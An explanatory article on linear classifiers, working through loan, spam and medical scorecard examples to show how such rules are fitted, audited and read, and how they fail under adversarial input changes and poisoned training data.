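# Linear classifiers as auditable baselines, and how they fail under adversarial inputs

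## What a linear classifier is and what an audit of one asks

A linear classifier is a rule that sorts cases into two classes by adding up weighted features and checking whether the total exceeds a threshold. A feature is any number that describes a case, such as how often a word occurs in an email, a patient's blood pressure, or an applicant's ratio of debt to income. Spam filters, credit scorecards and many medical severity scores take this form. People wrote such rules by hand long before computers fitted them to data. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), which argues for models that people can read, traces handwritten rules back to at least 1928. The Burgess model of that year gave offenders points for traits such as being a "recent immigrant", and more points meant a higher predicted chance of violating parole.

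A linear classifier's whole rule is a short list of numbers. Anyone with the list can recompute every decision by hand, which makes the rule unusually easy to check. But they can also easily attack it by working out which changes to a case would reverse its outcome.

### Score, boundary and probability

A linear classifier computes a score, w·x + b, where x is the list of a case's features, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant called the intercept. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the products, and then adds the intercept. A case falls in class 1 if its score is above zero and in class 0 otherwise. The inputs whose score is exactly zero form the decision boundary. With two features the boundary is a straight line, with three it is a flat plane, and with more it is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat plane in higher dimensions. The weights determine the boundary's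 orientation, and changing the intercept shifts it without turning it.

Suppose a lender uses a linear classifier to predict default (class 1) and refuses every applicant it assigns to that class. The lender records four features and standardises each one by subtracting its average over past applicants and dividing by its standard deviation, so 0 is average and 0.5 is half a standard deviation above average. The weights are w = (0.8, 1.2, −0.6, 0.4) and the intercept is −0.5. One applicant has x = (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.25).

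| Feature | Weight | Applicant's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Late payments | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Years employed | −0.6 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Recent credit applications | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Intercept | | | −0.5 |
| **Score** | | | **0.9** |

The score is above zero, so the lender refuses. Years employed has a negative weight, but this applicant has worked for less time than average, so the value is also negative and the product of the two raises the predicted risk.

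A score of 0.9 has no natural unit, so the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), converts it to a number between 0 and 1. A score of zero becomes 0.5, and 0.9 becomes 0.71, the applicant's estimated probability of default. The score is the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.71 means odds of about 2.46 to 1, and the logarithm of 2.46 is 0.9. This estimate needs some caution because it depends on how the lender fitted the model. The credit model in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), for example, uses balanced class weighting, which gives the rarer outcome more weight so that both outcomes have the same total weight. Where defaults are rare, a model fitted this way gives probabilities well above the real default rate unless someone corrects them afterwards.

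The cut-off is a separate matter from the weights. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* notes that a human chooses the classification threshold and that training does not. Cutting at a score of zero amounts to refusing anyone whose probability of default exceeds 0.5. A more relaxed lender might refuse only above 0.8, which corresponds to a score of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and the applicant above would then get the loan with every weight unchanged. (To keep the convention that class 1 begins at zero, the lender would lower the intercept by 1.39.)

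The margin is the score multiplied by the true label, which is +1 for class 1 and −1 for class 0. This applicant's margin is 0.9 if the decision is right (they would default) and −0.9 if it is wrong (they would have repaid).

Lenders' scorecards add a step before the multiplication. In the conventional kind, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes it, analysts sort each characteristic into categories, give every category a "weight of evidence", and multiply that value by a fitted coefficient. The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the category's share of all repaid loans divided by its share of all defaulted ones. A category that holds 10 per cent of the repaid loans and 20 per cent of the defaulted ones gets ln(0.1/0.2), or −0.69. Every borrower in the category gets that value regardless of the rest of their record, so the score is still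 a sum of separate contributions, and a bank can trace a refusal to, say, recent payment problems or heavy use of available credit. Scoring systems in medicine and criminal justice often use small whole-number points, which make the sum simple enough to do at a bedside.

### What an auditor can and cannot read off the rule

An audit is a check, by someone other than the builder, of what a model uses, how it reaches its outputs and where it fails. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of software for analysing DNA evidence, adopts a definition from Birhane and colleagues that makes accountability the aim of any audit. On that view, measuring performance is not enough, because somebody must also answer for the result. The paper warns of "audit washing", where a weak audit lends credibility to a bad system. Its example is New York City's law on automated hiring tools, under which an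 audit may satisfy the legal requirements and still assess bias incompletely.

Auditors also vary in how independent they are of the builder. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI agents, ranks this independence from self-review, to a second team in the same reporting line, to an outside firm paid by the audited company, to an auditor whom another party appoints and pays and who can enforce access. According to the paper, most third-party audits of algorithms today are paid for by the audited company. A bank's own model-validation department would usually rank only one step above self-review.

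An audit also depends on what the auditor can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes black-box access, where the auditor can only submit inputs and observe outputs, from white-box access to the system's internal workings and "outside-the-box" access to the information around it. The gap between black-box and white-box access is very large for a large neural network but very small for the loan rule. If the lender's system returns probabilities, an auditor can recover the whole rule, up to rounding, with five queries. The first sets every feature to zero and gives the intercept, and each of the others raises one feature by one unit and gives its weight.

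With the numbers in hand, some questions have exact answers.

- Which features count? Those with a non-zero weight, and no others. The list of omissions can matter as much as the list of features. COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending, leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.
- In which direction does each feature push, and how far? The sign and size of its weight give the answer, and the answer is the same for every applicant.
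- What would reverse a given decision? Bringing the loan applicant's late payments down to the average removes 0.6 and leaves a score of 0.3, still a refusal. Bringing the debt ratio down to the average as well removes another 0.4, and at −0.1 the lender grants the loan.

A short rule also makes it practical to check that the clerk typed the right numbers. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, and Rudin calculates that if 1 per cent of entries had typing errors, more than half of all forms would contain at least one. At the same error rate, about 4 per cent of four-feature forms would contain an error, and the applicant can read all four entries.

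Other questions can't be answered from the weights, as a dispute in Austria shows. In 2018 the Austrian public employment service, the AMS, announced a statistical model that would sort job seekers by their prospects and steer support towards the middle group. The published documentation included an illustrative version of the model. Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020) analysed it alongside other official papers in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*. They reported that being female lowered the score by 0.14, and that a variable for care duties applied only to women. The head of the AMS replied that care duties had hardly any observable effect on men's job prospects, and the agency held that the model captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. The weights showed how the model used gender. The dispute was over whether the −0.14 measured discrimination by employers,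 and whether an agency that exists to help job seekers should act on it.

An auditor cannot tell from the weights whether the labels are right. The Austrian model put people in the top group if they had more than a 66 per cent chance of at least three months' employment within the next seven. Someone who works for a total of two months counts as a failure under that definition, and the weights are fitted to it. A lender has a further problem because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Labels can also reflect past prejudice. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) imitates a hiring system that has learned from biased decisions by training a logistic regression (a linear classifier fitted through the logistic function) on outcome data, with protected traits included as features. The model picks up those traits because they predicted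 the historical outcomes, so it does well when judged against its training data.

The weights also do not show whether a permitted feature stands in for a protected trait. A reoffending model with race removed can still use what age and criminal history reveal about race, and Rudin reports that both correlated with race in all of her datasets. Standard fairness measures may miss the problem too. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) reports twelve versions of a credit default model, with accuracies between 0.76 and 0.78, that looked fair on three common measures but relied heavily on marital status. This supports the demand in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that auditors choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's. However, a model's reliance on marital status does not establish that marital status is acting as a substitute for gender. To test that, an auditor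 needs records of the applicants' gender, which the model does not contain.

The third gap is causation. A weight of −0.6 on years employed means that longer employment lowers the predicted risk when the other features stay the same, but not that staying in a job another year makes anyone more likely to repay. Perhaps steady people both keep jobs and pay debts. Rudin distinguishes how a model works from how the world works. She cites a neural network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" printed in the image, which describes the equipment, not the patient's lungs. If a linear classifier had a feature for that word, its weight would be visible, but it would still take someone who knows hospitals to see why it was there. All three gaps require information that the model doesn't contain, such as how the lender defined default, where the records came from, and who is missing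 from them.

### Three roles

The value of auditing the weights depends on how the classifier is used. When it is the deployed decision rule, as in the loan example, its score determines the decision, so the exact answers above apply to real refusals.

A baseline is a simple model, fitted to the same data, that a more complex model must beat to justify its complexity. It may never be used to make decisions. Rudin proposes that organisations introducing opaque models for high-stakes decisions should have to report the accuracy of readable ones too, so that buyers can see how much accuracy the opacity gains them. This comparison uses only the baseline's accuracy. The baseline's weights don't describe the opaque model, because two models can give the same output in most cases while using different features. People forget this, as when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to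 COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not use race at all beyond its correlation with age and criminal history.

The linear classifier may also be the readable component of a larger system. The hybrid in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* starts from a logistic scorecard and uses residual learning, in which a further model learns to correct what the scorecard misses. A linear classifier might also screen the inputs to another model. *FeatureLens* (2025) detects pictures doctored to fool an image classifier by measuring properties such as the amount of fine-grained detail. According to its theoretical analysis, if doctoring shifts those properties by more than they vary within a class, some linear classifier can separate doctored pictures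 from clean ones, though the method's own detector need not be linear. When a linear classifier is only part of a system, the exact answers cover only that part. Suppose the loan scorecard gives 0.9 and a correcting model adds −1.1. The total is −0.2, so the lender grants the loan, although every feature contribution in the scorecard pointed towards refusal. An auditor who read only the scorecard would wrongly conclude that the loan was refused.

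### Changed inputs and how to measure them

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, limited in size, that someone chooses in order to cause a wrong decision. If a credit applicant reverses a decision by paying off a loan, the new decision may well be right, because the facts have changed. The same arithmetic reverses the decision if the applicant moves the debt to a relative until the credit check is over, but then only the record has changed.

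NIST (2025), the American standards institute, uses the term evasion for attacks like this, in which the attacker alters the inputs to a finished model that is already in use. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data, so the fitted weights themselves are wrong, and an auditor who recomputes decisions from those weights will reproduce the damage without noticing it. In spam filtering, researchers demonstrated evasion of linear filters in 2004 and poisoning in 2008. Evasion is the main concern from here on, because the weights of a linear classifier show precisely how to do it. An attacker who has a published scorecard but not the data behind it has what NIST calls "gray-box", or partial, knowledge, which is enough to evade a linear rule.

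Limiting the size of a change requires a way to measure it, such as a norm. Suppose the loan applicant makes the debt ratio look 0.3 lower and late payments 0.4 lower, and leaves the other two features unchanged.

- The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes: 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. A taxi on a street grid covers this kind of distance.
- The L2 norm is the straight-line distance: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- The L∞ norm is the largest single change: 0.4.

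The score falls by 0.8 × 0.3 + 1.2 × 0.4 = 0.72, to 0.18, and the lender still refuses. Whether the attacker could have done more depends on the perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change allowed in a stated norm. A budget of 0.4 in L∞ permits this change and would let the applicant shift all four features by 0.4 at once. A budget of 0.4 in L2 rules it out, because the change measures 0.5 in that norm. The choice of norm is therefore an assumption about the attacker. L∞ suits an attacker who can change every feature slightly, such as every pixel in a photograph, while L1 suits one who is limited by the total change across all features.

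A budget also allows accuracy to be measured in two ways. If a classifier gets 90 of 100 unchanged cases right, its clean accuracy is 90 per cent. If only 70 of the 100 are still right after the worst change within the budget, its robust accuracy is 70 per cent.

Norms are convenient but somewhat crude. A loan applicant can easily put off a few credit applications but can't quickly and honestly add half a standard deviation to their years of employment, and all three norms treat the two changes alike. NIST reports the same difficulty in computer security, where attacks borrowed from image recognition often produce network traffic that could not exist.

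## Choosing and fitting a linear classifier, and what each type assumes

The lender in the loan example already had its weights. Such weights have to come from past cases, and several methods can produce them. All of these methods produce the same kind of rule, so an auditor who has only the finished numbers usually can't tell which one was used. But the weights can differ a great deal for the same data, because each method defines a good fit differently and makes its own assumptions about the cases.

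Linear discriminant analysis and naive Bayes model how the features are distributed in each class and derive the boundary from that model. Logistic regression, the linear support vector machine and the integer scoring system fit the weights directly, so that mistakes on the training data are few or small.

### Linear discriminant analysis

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) goes back to work by Ronald Fisher in 1936. In its usual form, it assumes that the features of each class follow a normal distribution, the bell curve extended to several dimensions, and that the classes differ only in their means. The analyst estimates the class means, μ1 and μ0, directly from the data, along with the shared covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. LDA then assigns each new case to the more probable class. If the assumptions hold, no other rule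 makes fewer errors on average.

The weights come from comparing the heights of the two bell curves at a point x. The logarithm of their ratio is

−½(x − μ1)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ1) + ½(x − μ0)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ0)

where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of Σ and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying out the brackets gives −½xᵀΣ⁻¹x from the first term and +½xᵀΣ⁻¹x from the second. These cancel, and they were the only parts that contained x twice. This remains:

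(μ1 − μ0)ᵀΣ⁻¹x − ½(μ1 + μ0)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ1 − μ0)

The expression is linear in x, with weights w = Σ⁻¹(μ1 − μ0). The second part is constant, so it goes into the intercept, along with the log of the ratio of the class sizes.

The cancellation depends on both classes having the same covariance Σ. If their covariances differ, the term −½xᵀ(Σ1⁻¹ − Σ0⁻¹)x remains, and because it contains squares and products of features, the boundary is curved. Suppose a single measurement averages 0 in both classes, with a standard deviation of 1 in class 0 and 2 in class 1, and the classes are equally common. Class 1 is then more probable when the measurement is above 1.36 or below −1.36. A single cut-off cannot express that rule, and LDA cannot separate the classes because it relies on a difference between their averages, which here are equal.

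Now take a two-feature example. The class means are (1, 0) for class 1 and (0, 0) for class 0, both variances are 1, the correlation between the features is 0.8, and the classes are equally common. The determinant of Σ is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so

w = (1/0.36) × (1, −0.8) = (2.78, −2.22)

and the intercept is −1.39. The second feature has the same average in both classes and yet gets a large negative weight, because it helps to cancel noise in the first.

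The score averages 1.39 in class 1 and −1.39 in class 0, with a standard deviation of 1.67 in each, so the boundary is 0.83 standard deviations from each average. Because the scores are normally distributed, the classifier classifies 79.8 per cent of cases correctly. With the first feature alone, the best cut-off is 0.5, which is only half a standard deviation from each class average, and the accuracy is 69.1 per cent.

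The analyst can often detect a broken assumption before fitting by plotting each feature separately for the two classes, looking for long tails or unequal spreads, and comparing the two covariance matrices (Box's M test does this formally). After fitting, a histogram of the scores should show two bell curves of similar width. If one is much wider, the errors will be concentrated in one class and the probabilities will be wrong. LDA also fails when there are more features than cases, because the estimated Σ has no inverse, and its weights vary widely from sample to sample well before that point. A common remedy is shrinkage, which moves the estimate towards a simpler matrix.

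LDA suits roughly bell-shaped measurements and modest amounts of data. Even when the classes' covariances differ somewhat, its straight boundary may predict better than a curved one, because the curved boundary requires estimating a separate covariance matrix for each class. With 20 features, each matrix contains 210 distinct numbers.

### Naive Bayes

Naive Bayes also describes each class, but it assumes that the features are independent within each class. The analyst can therefore estimate each feature's distribution separately, in one pass through the data. To get the log-odds that a case belongs to class 1, the analyst starts with the overall log-odds of class 1 and adds, for each feature, the logarithm of how many times as common the case's value is in class 1 as in class 0.

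For yes/no features, this sum is a linear classifier. Suppose the word "free" appears in 20 per cent of spam and 2 per cent of ordinary email. Its presence adds ln(0.20/0.02) = 2.30 to the score and its absence adds ln(0.80/0.98) = −0.20, so the weight is the difference, 2.50, and the −0.20 goes into the intercept. The weight of evidence in a lender's scorecard is the same kind of logarithm with its sign reversed. However, the scorecard's fitted coefficients can discount overlapping characteristics, whereas naive Bayes counts each one in full. For normally distributed features, the rule is linear only if each feature has the same variance in both classes.

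Naive Bayes goes wrong when features overlap, because it counts the same evidence more than once. Suppose "free" and "offer" always appear together, and both are ten times as common in spam as in other mail. Seeing the pair should multiply the odds of spam by 10, but naive Bayes multiplies them by 100. Starting from even odds, it estimates a 99 per cent chance of spam when the correct figure is 91. Signs of this problem are strong correlations between features within a class, and predicted probabilities that crowd near 0 and 1 and are wrong more often than they should be.

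Ignoring a correlation can also lose information. In the two-feature example, naive Bayes treats the correlation of 0.8 as zero. The second feature has the same average in both classes, so its weight becomes 0, and accuracy drops from 79.8 per cent to 69.1 per cent, the accuracy of the first feature alone. Counting cannot recover the lost information because it doesn't measure pairs of features.

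A more ordinary failure occurs when a word never appears in one of the classes. The logarithm is then infinite, so that word alone determines the decision. Analysts avoid this by adding a small number to every count.

Naive Bayes is still a sensible choice when there are thousands of features and few examples, as in sorting text, because there is too little data to estimate every correlation between features. Its decisions can be good even when its probabilities are much too confident, because double-counting correlated features often exaggerates a score without changing its sign.

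### Logistic regression

Logistic regression fits the weights that minimise the average logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), over the training cases, without modelling how the features are distributed in each class. The loss is 0.05 for a case with a margin of 3, which is well on the correct side of the boundary, 0.69 for a case on the boundary, and 2.13 for a case with a margin of −2.

Logistic regression's main assumption is that the log-odds are linear. One more unit of a feature must add the same amount to the log-odds, whatever its starting value and whatever the other features are. LDA's stronger assumption about normal distributions implies this too. When that stronger assumption is true, both methods estimate the same weights, and LDA needs fewer cases to do so accurately. When features are skewed or are yes/no answers, logistic regression is usually the safer choice.

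The analyst checks for linearity by dividing a feature into bands and plotting the observed log-odds in each. Suppose the youngest, middle and oldest thirds of loan applicants default at rates of 10, 4 and 10 per cent. The log-odds are −2.2, −3.2 and −2.2, so they fall and then rise, whereas the model assumes a straight line. A model fitted on age alone would give age a weight near zero and predict a default risk of about 8 per cent for everyone, and a reader of the weights would wrongly conclude that age is irrelevant. Replacing age with a yes/no feature for each band solves this and keeps the rule linear. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, generally convert features this way, and they maintain that models of this form can be as accurate as the best machine learning models.

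The fit also breaks down when the features separate the classes perfectly. Suppose a model has no intercept and a single feature that is always 1 in class 1 and −1 in class 0. Every case then has a margin equal to the weight w. The loss is 0.31 at w = 1, 0.007 at w = 5 and 0.00005 at w = 10, and it keeps falling as w grows. There is no best weight, so the fitted weight depends on the software's step limit or tolerance. The signs are enormous weights with even larger standard errors, and probabilities that are all practically 0 or 1. One feature can cause this even when the others don't separate the classes. If all twelve past applicants with a bankruptcy defaulted, the weight on bankruptcy keeps growing, even though defaulters and non-defaulters overlap among the other applicants.

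The standard fix is to add a penalty on large weights. With a penalty of 0.05w² in the example above, the minimum is at about w = 1.6. A penalty on the squares of the weights (ridge) shrinks all of them, while a penalty on their absolute values (lasso) also sets some to exactly zero. The chosen strength of the penalty affects every weight, so an auditor needs to know it.

Logistic regression is the usual choice when the user needs a probability. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 30 per cent of the cases to which it assigns a 30 per cent risk turn out positive. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, explain that minimising the logistic loss gives calibrated estimates provided that a logistic curve describes the risk. Users can check calibration by grouping fresh cases by predicted risk and comparing each group's predicted risk with its observed rate.

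Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. One model that Ustun and Rudin built as a comparison gave every customer in a telemarketing dataset an 11.9 per cent chance of opening a bank account. Its calibration error was tiny because 11.3 per cent did open one, but its scores didn't distinguish between customers. Ustun and Rudin therefore also report the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. That model's AUC was 0.5, the same as guessing.

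### The linear support vector machine

The linear support vector machine (SVM) replaces the logistic loss with the hinge loss, which is 1 minus the margin, or zero once the margin reaches 1. It also penalizes the squared L2 norm of the weights, ‖w‖². A case with a margin of 1 lies at a distance of 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, so keeping ‖w‖ small keeps a wide empty strip between the classes. Distance from the boundary can also measure robustness to attack.

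| Margin | Share of errors (0–1 loss) | Logistic loss | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| −2 | 1 | 2.13 | 3 |
| −20 | 1 | 20.0 | 21 |

Cases with margins above 1 have zero loss, and the analyst could delete them without changing the fit. The boundary depends only on the support vectors, which are the cases inside the strip, on its edge or on the wrong side. If nearly every training case is a support vector, either the classes overlap heavily or the penalty on w is too strong.

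The SVM assumes that distances in the feature space are meaningful, though it assumes nothing about how the features are distributed. If the lender switches from years of employment to months, the same rule needs a weight one-twelfth as large, which adds only 1/144 as much to the penalty. The new fit therefore gives employment more influence, although no fact about any applicant has changed. Penalised logistic regression has the same weakness. Standardising the features first prevents this, and refitting with different units shows whether the choice of units affects the decisions.

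A classifier fitted with the hinge loss outputs a score, not a probability. If each case's score could be set freely, minimising the hinge loss would give a score of exactly 1 both to a case with a 70 per cent chance of class 1 and to a case with a 95 per cent chance. Minimising the logistic loss would give them scores of 0.85 and 2.94, from which the probabilities can be recovered. Liu and colleagues make the related point that any classifier fitted to optimise only one decision point generally can't be calibrated well. Analysts often convert finished scores to probabilities by fitting a logistic curve to them, a step called Platt scaling. When Ustun and Rudin tried this on badly rounded risk scores, it spread the estimates out more sensibly, but some higher scores still had a lower observed risk than the scores below them.

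An SVM is suitable when only the decision matters, and it handles many features well. It is less suitable when people must read the rule, because the squared penalty rarely sets any weight to zero. An absolute-value penalty does set some weights to zero, but Vidal and Ferry (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that it gives only weak, indirect control over how many features remain.

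### Integer scoring systems

A scoring system is a linear classifier with few features and small whole-number weights. Many were not fitted to data. Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, give the example of CHADS2, a stroke score for which a panel of doctors agreed on 2 points for a previous stroke and 1 each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more. By contrast, the builders of SAPS II, an intensive-care score, fitted a logistic regression to data, multiplied its weights by 10 and rounded them.

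Rounding a linear model's coefficients to whole numbers can badly distort its predictions. Rudin's lecture slides, *Scoring Systems*, show a penalised logistic regression for predicting seizures. It has a weight of 1.42 on certain brain-wave patterns, weights of 0.31, 0.26, 0.25 and 0.21 on four other signs, and an intercept of −2.54. Rounding changes the first weight to 1, the other four to 0 and the intercept to −3. The original model predicts a seizure risk of 25 per cent for a patient with only the brain-wave patterns and 48 per cent for a patient with all five signs, while the rounded model predicts 12 per cent for both.

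Multiplying by 10 before rounding keeps all five signs, with weights of 14, 3, 3, 3 and 2 and an intercept of −25. But the first patient's score is now −11, which has to be divided by 10 before it is converted to a probability. Converting it directly gives about 0.002 per cent. Ustun and Rudin tested a common version of this method, which scales the largest weight to 5, and found that it ranked people tolerably well but gave badly wrong probabilities. On census income data, its calibration error was 19.5 per cent, compared with 2.6 per cent for their own method.

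Their alternative is to search among the whole-number weights from the start. SLIM (Supersparse Linear Integer Model), from the 2015 paper, minimises

share of training cases decided wrongly + C0 × number of features used

with each weight restricted to a range such as −10 to 10. The constant C0 has a plain meaning. At C0 = 0.01, a feature stays in only if it improves training accuracy by at least one percentage point. A further penalty, too small to affect either term, makes the search prefer weights of (1, 1) to the equivalent (2, 2). The analyst can also impose hard limits, such as a maximum rate of false alarms.

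SLIM gives yes/no decisions at one cut-off, without probabilities. RiskSLIM, from the 2016 paper, replaces the error rate with the logistic loss, so it produces risk estimates. Like ordinary logistic regression, it assumes linear log-odds. Its weights are limited to a fixed range, typically −5 to 5, so they can't grow without limit when the classes are linearly separable.

The search is difficult because ten features with eleven possible weights each give about 26 billion combinations, even before choosing an intercept. RiskSLIM avoids trying them all.

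1. It temporarily allows fractional weights and replaces the curved loss with straight-line approximations that never exceed it. This easier problem gives a lower limit on the loss that any whole-number solution could achieve.
2. If the best answer contains a fraction, say a weight of 3.5, it splits the problem into one branch with that weight at 3 or less and another with it at 4 or more.
3. If the answer is all whole numbers, it computes the true loss there and adds another straight line to improve the approximation.
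4. It discards any branch whose lower limit is worse than the best whole-number solution found so far.

When the lower limit meets the best solution, this proves that no better scorecard exists within the rules. If the scorecard still performs badly on its own training data, an auditor then knows that the cause is the restrictions or the features, not a poor search. With 20 minutes per dataset, Ustun and Rudin obtained this proof for five-feature models on two of six datasets. On a spam dataset, the best solution and the lower limit were still 27.8 per cent apart, but the resulting model had an AUC of 0.928 on held-out emails, compared with 0.620 for plain rounding. According to Vidal and Ferry, exact searches have become practical partly because general-purpose solvers are now a thousand to a million times faster than in the early 2000s.

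The published RiskSLIM scorecard 2HELPS2B uses an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, to estimate whether an intensive-care patient will have a seizure in the next 24 hours. Its developers fitted it to 5,427 recordings from 41 hospitals, with 87 candidate features.

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Any EEG pattern with a frequency above 2 Hz | 1 |
| Epileptiform discharges | 1 |
| Any of three named patterns (LPD, LRDA or BiPD) | 1 |
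| Patterns overlaid with fast or sharp activity | 1 |
| Previous seizures | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |

| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | over 95% |

The second table is the logistic function with an intercept of −3, so each point multiplies the odds of a seizure by e, or about 2.7. A patient with previous seizures and brief rhythmic discharges has 3 points and a risk of 50 per cent. On held-out patients, the scorecard had an AUC of 0.819 and a calibration error of 2.7 per cent. A penalised logistic regression with 29 features and fractional weights had an AUC of 0.844 and a calibration error of 2.6 per cent, so the simpler scorecard ranked patients slightly less well but was calibrated almost as well. Rudin, one of the method's inventors, reports that the score still performed well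 in a separate group of 2,111 patients, and that two hospital systems using it cut EEG monitoring time per patient by 63.6 per cent.

The search slows down a lot when features are numerous and correlated. Liu and colleagues found that RiskSLIM could not finish within 15 minutes on a credit dataset for any model with more than one feature. Their method, FasterRisk, builds good models with fractional coefficients one feature at a time, then tries a range of multipliers on the coefficients before rounding them. It stores the chosen multiplier in the risk table so that the probabilities stay right. FasterRisk takes minutes but does not prove that its answer is the best, and it returns a collection of scorecards that perform about equally well. Two of its scorecards for breast lesions had test AUCs of 0.853 and 0.859, but one subtracted 2 points for an oval shape, while the other did not use oval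 shape and added a point for being 45 or older. An auditor who sees one scorecard should ask which others fit the data about equally well.

Newer methods optimise different objectives. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (Chi and Birbil, 2026) optimises net benefit, which credits true alarms and subtracts false ones with a weight set by the cut-off. At a cut-off of 20 per cent, for example, four false alarms cancel one true alarm. *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026) optimises ranking instead.

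A scoring system suits cases where people must apply the rule by hand or debate it in a meeting. Its typical faults come from cutoffs and rounding. A patient aged 74 and one aged 75 may differ by a whole point, and with so few possible totals, a badly built score may show a lower observed risk at 4 points than at 3. A table of observed risk for each total shows any such reversal.

### Bad and planted training points

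All five methods depend on the training data, but some mistakes in it do more damage than others. Suppose someone swaps the labels of a random 10 per cent of each class in the two-feature example. With plenty of data, LDA's weights shrink from (2.78, −2.22) to (1.78, −1.42), and its intercept shrinks by the same factor, 0.64. The boundary therefore does not move, and every decision stays the same. The only damage is to the probabilities, which all move closer to a half.

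A single extreme value can do more harm than all those swapped labels. Suppose the training data has 100 cases from each class that match the stated averages and covariances exactly, plus one more class 1 case at (1, 20), perhaps because a clerk left the decimal point out of 2.0. The extra case changes the weights to (1.21, −0.26) and lowers accuracy on new cases from 79.8 to 72.4 per cent. It inflates the estimated variance of the second feature, so LDA gives that feature little weight. With even more extreme values, accuracy levels off at about 69 per cent.

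An attacker who can choose a training point will try to do more damage than a typing error would. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov report that one planted training image raised the error rate of linear SVMs on handwritten digits from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent.

The loss function affects how much influence one point can have. Logistic and hinge losses keep growing as a mislabelled case moves further beyond the boundary, so reducing one huge error can outweigh adding several small ones elsewhere. SLIM counts a case with a margin of −20 as one error, the same as a case that is barely wrong. Ustun and Rudin describe scoring systems fitted this way as completely robust to outliers. They are right that an outlier's distance gives it no extra influence, but an attacker who plants enough mislabelled cases near the boundary can still change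 which weights fit best.

An auditor can't see any of this in the finished weights. With the training data, though, an auditor can refit the model leaving out one case at a time, or all the cases from one batch or supplier, and see which removals change the weights or reverse decisions. Removing whole batches is the more informative test, because when planted points resemble one another, removing just one may have little effect while the others remain.

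## Reading the weights

A fitted linear classifier is presented as a list of weights, whichever method produced it. A careful reader puts the features on a common scale, converts logistic weights to odds ratios, lists each feature's contribution to a decision, and refits the model on resampled data to see which weights are stable. These steps describe the model accurately, but they are a much poorer guide to how each feature relates to the class, because each weight depends on all the other features in the model.

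### From weights to statements

The size of a weight depends on its feature's unit, so weights can be compared only on a common scale. The lender has already standardised the loan features, so its weights are directly comparable. A reader with unstandardised weights can make them comparable by multiplying each one by its feature's standard deviation. Rare yes/no features are an exception and are better left in their original unit. If 2 per cent of applicants have a past bankruptcy, the standard deviation is only 0.14, and a weight of 2 shrinks to 0.28 even though a bankruptcy still adds 2 to the score.

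In logistic regression, the score is the logarithm of the odds, so adding to the score multiplies the odds. Increasing a feature by one unit multiplies the odds by e raised to the power of its weight, which is called the feature's odds ratio.

| Feature | Weight | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 0.8 | 2.23 |
| Late payments | 1.2 | 3.32 |
| Years employed | −0.6 | 0.55 |
| Recent credit applications | 0.4 | 1.49 |

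An increase of one standard deviation in late payments multiplies the odds of default by 3.32 if the other features stay the same. Inverting the ratios below 1 makes it easier to compare features that lower the risk with features that raise it. The 0.55 for years employed becomes 1.82, a larger effect than the 1.49 for recent credit applications.

An odds ratio of 3.32 means that the odds, not the probability, are multiplied by 3.32. People often misread it as "three times as likely", which is nearly right when the outcome is rare but badly wrong when it is common. An applicant with a 2 per cent risk of default moves to 6.3 per cent, but the applicant in the loan example moves only from 71 to 89 per cent. A support vector machine's score is not a log-odds, so its weights cannot be read as odds ratios.

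Late payments contributed most to the refused applicant's score, at 0.6, followed by debt ratio at 0.4. These figures compare the applicant with the average past applicant, because the lender set the average at zero. A different comparison can change the order, so a list of contributions is incomplete unless it names the comparison. Suppose the people who got loans average −0.5 on debt ratio and −0.1 on late payments. Compared with them, the applicant's debt ratio contributes 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8 and late payments contribute 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72, so debt ratio becomes the main reason for the refusal under the same rule.

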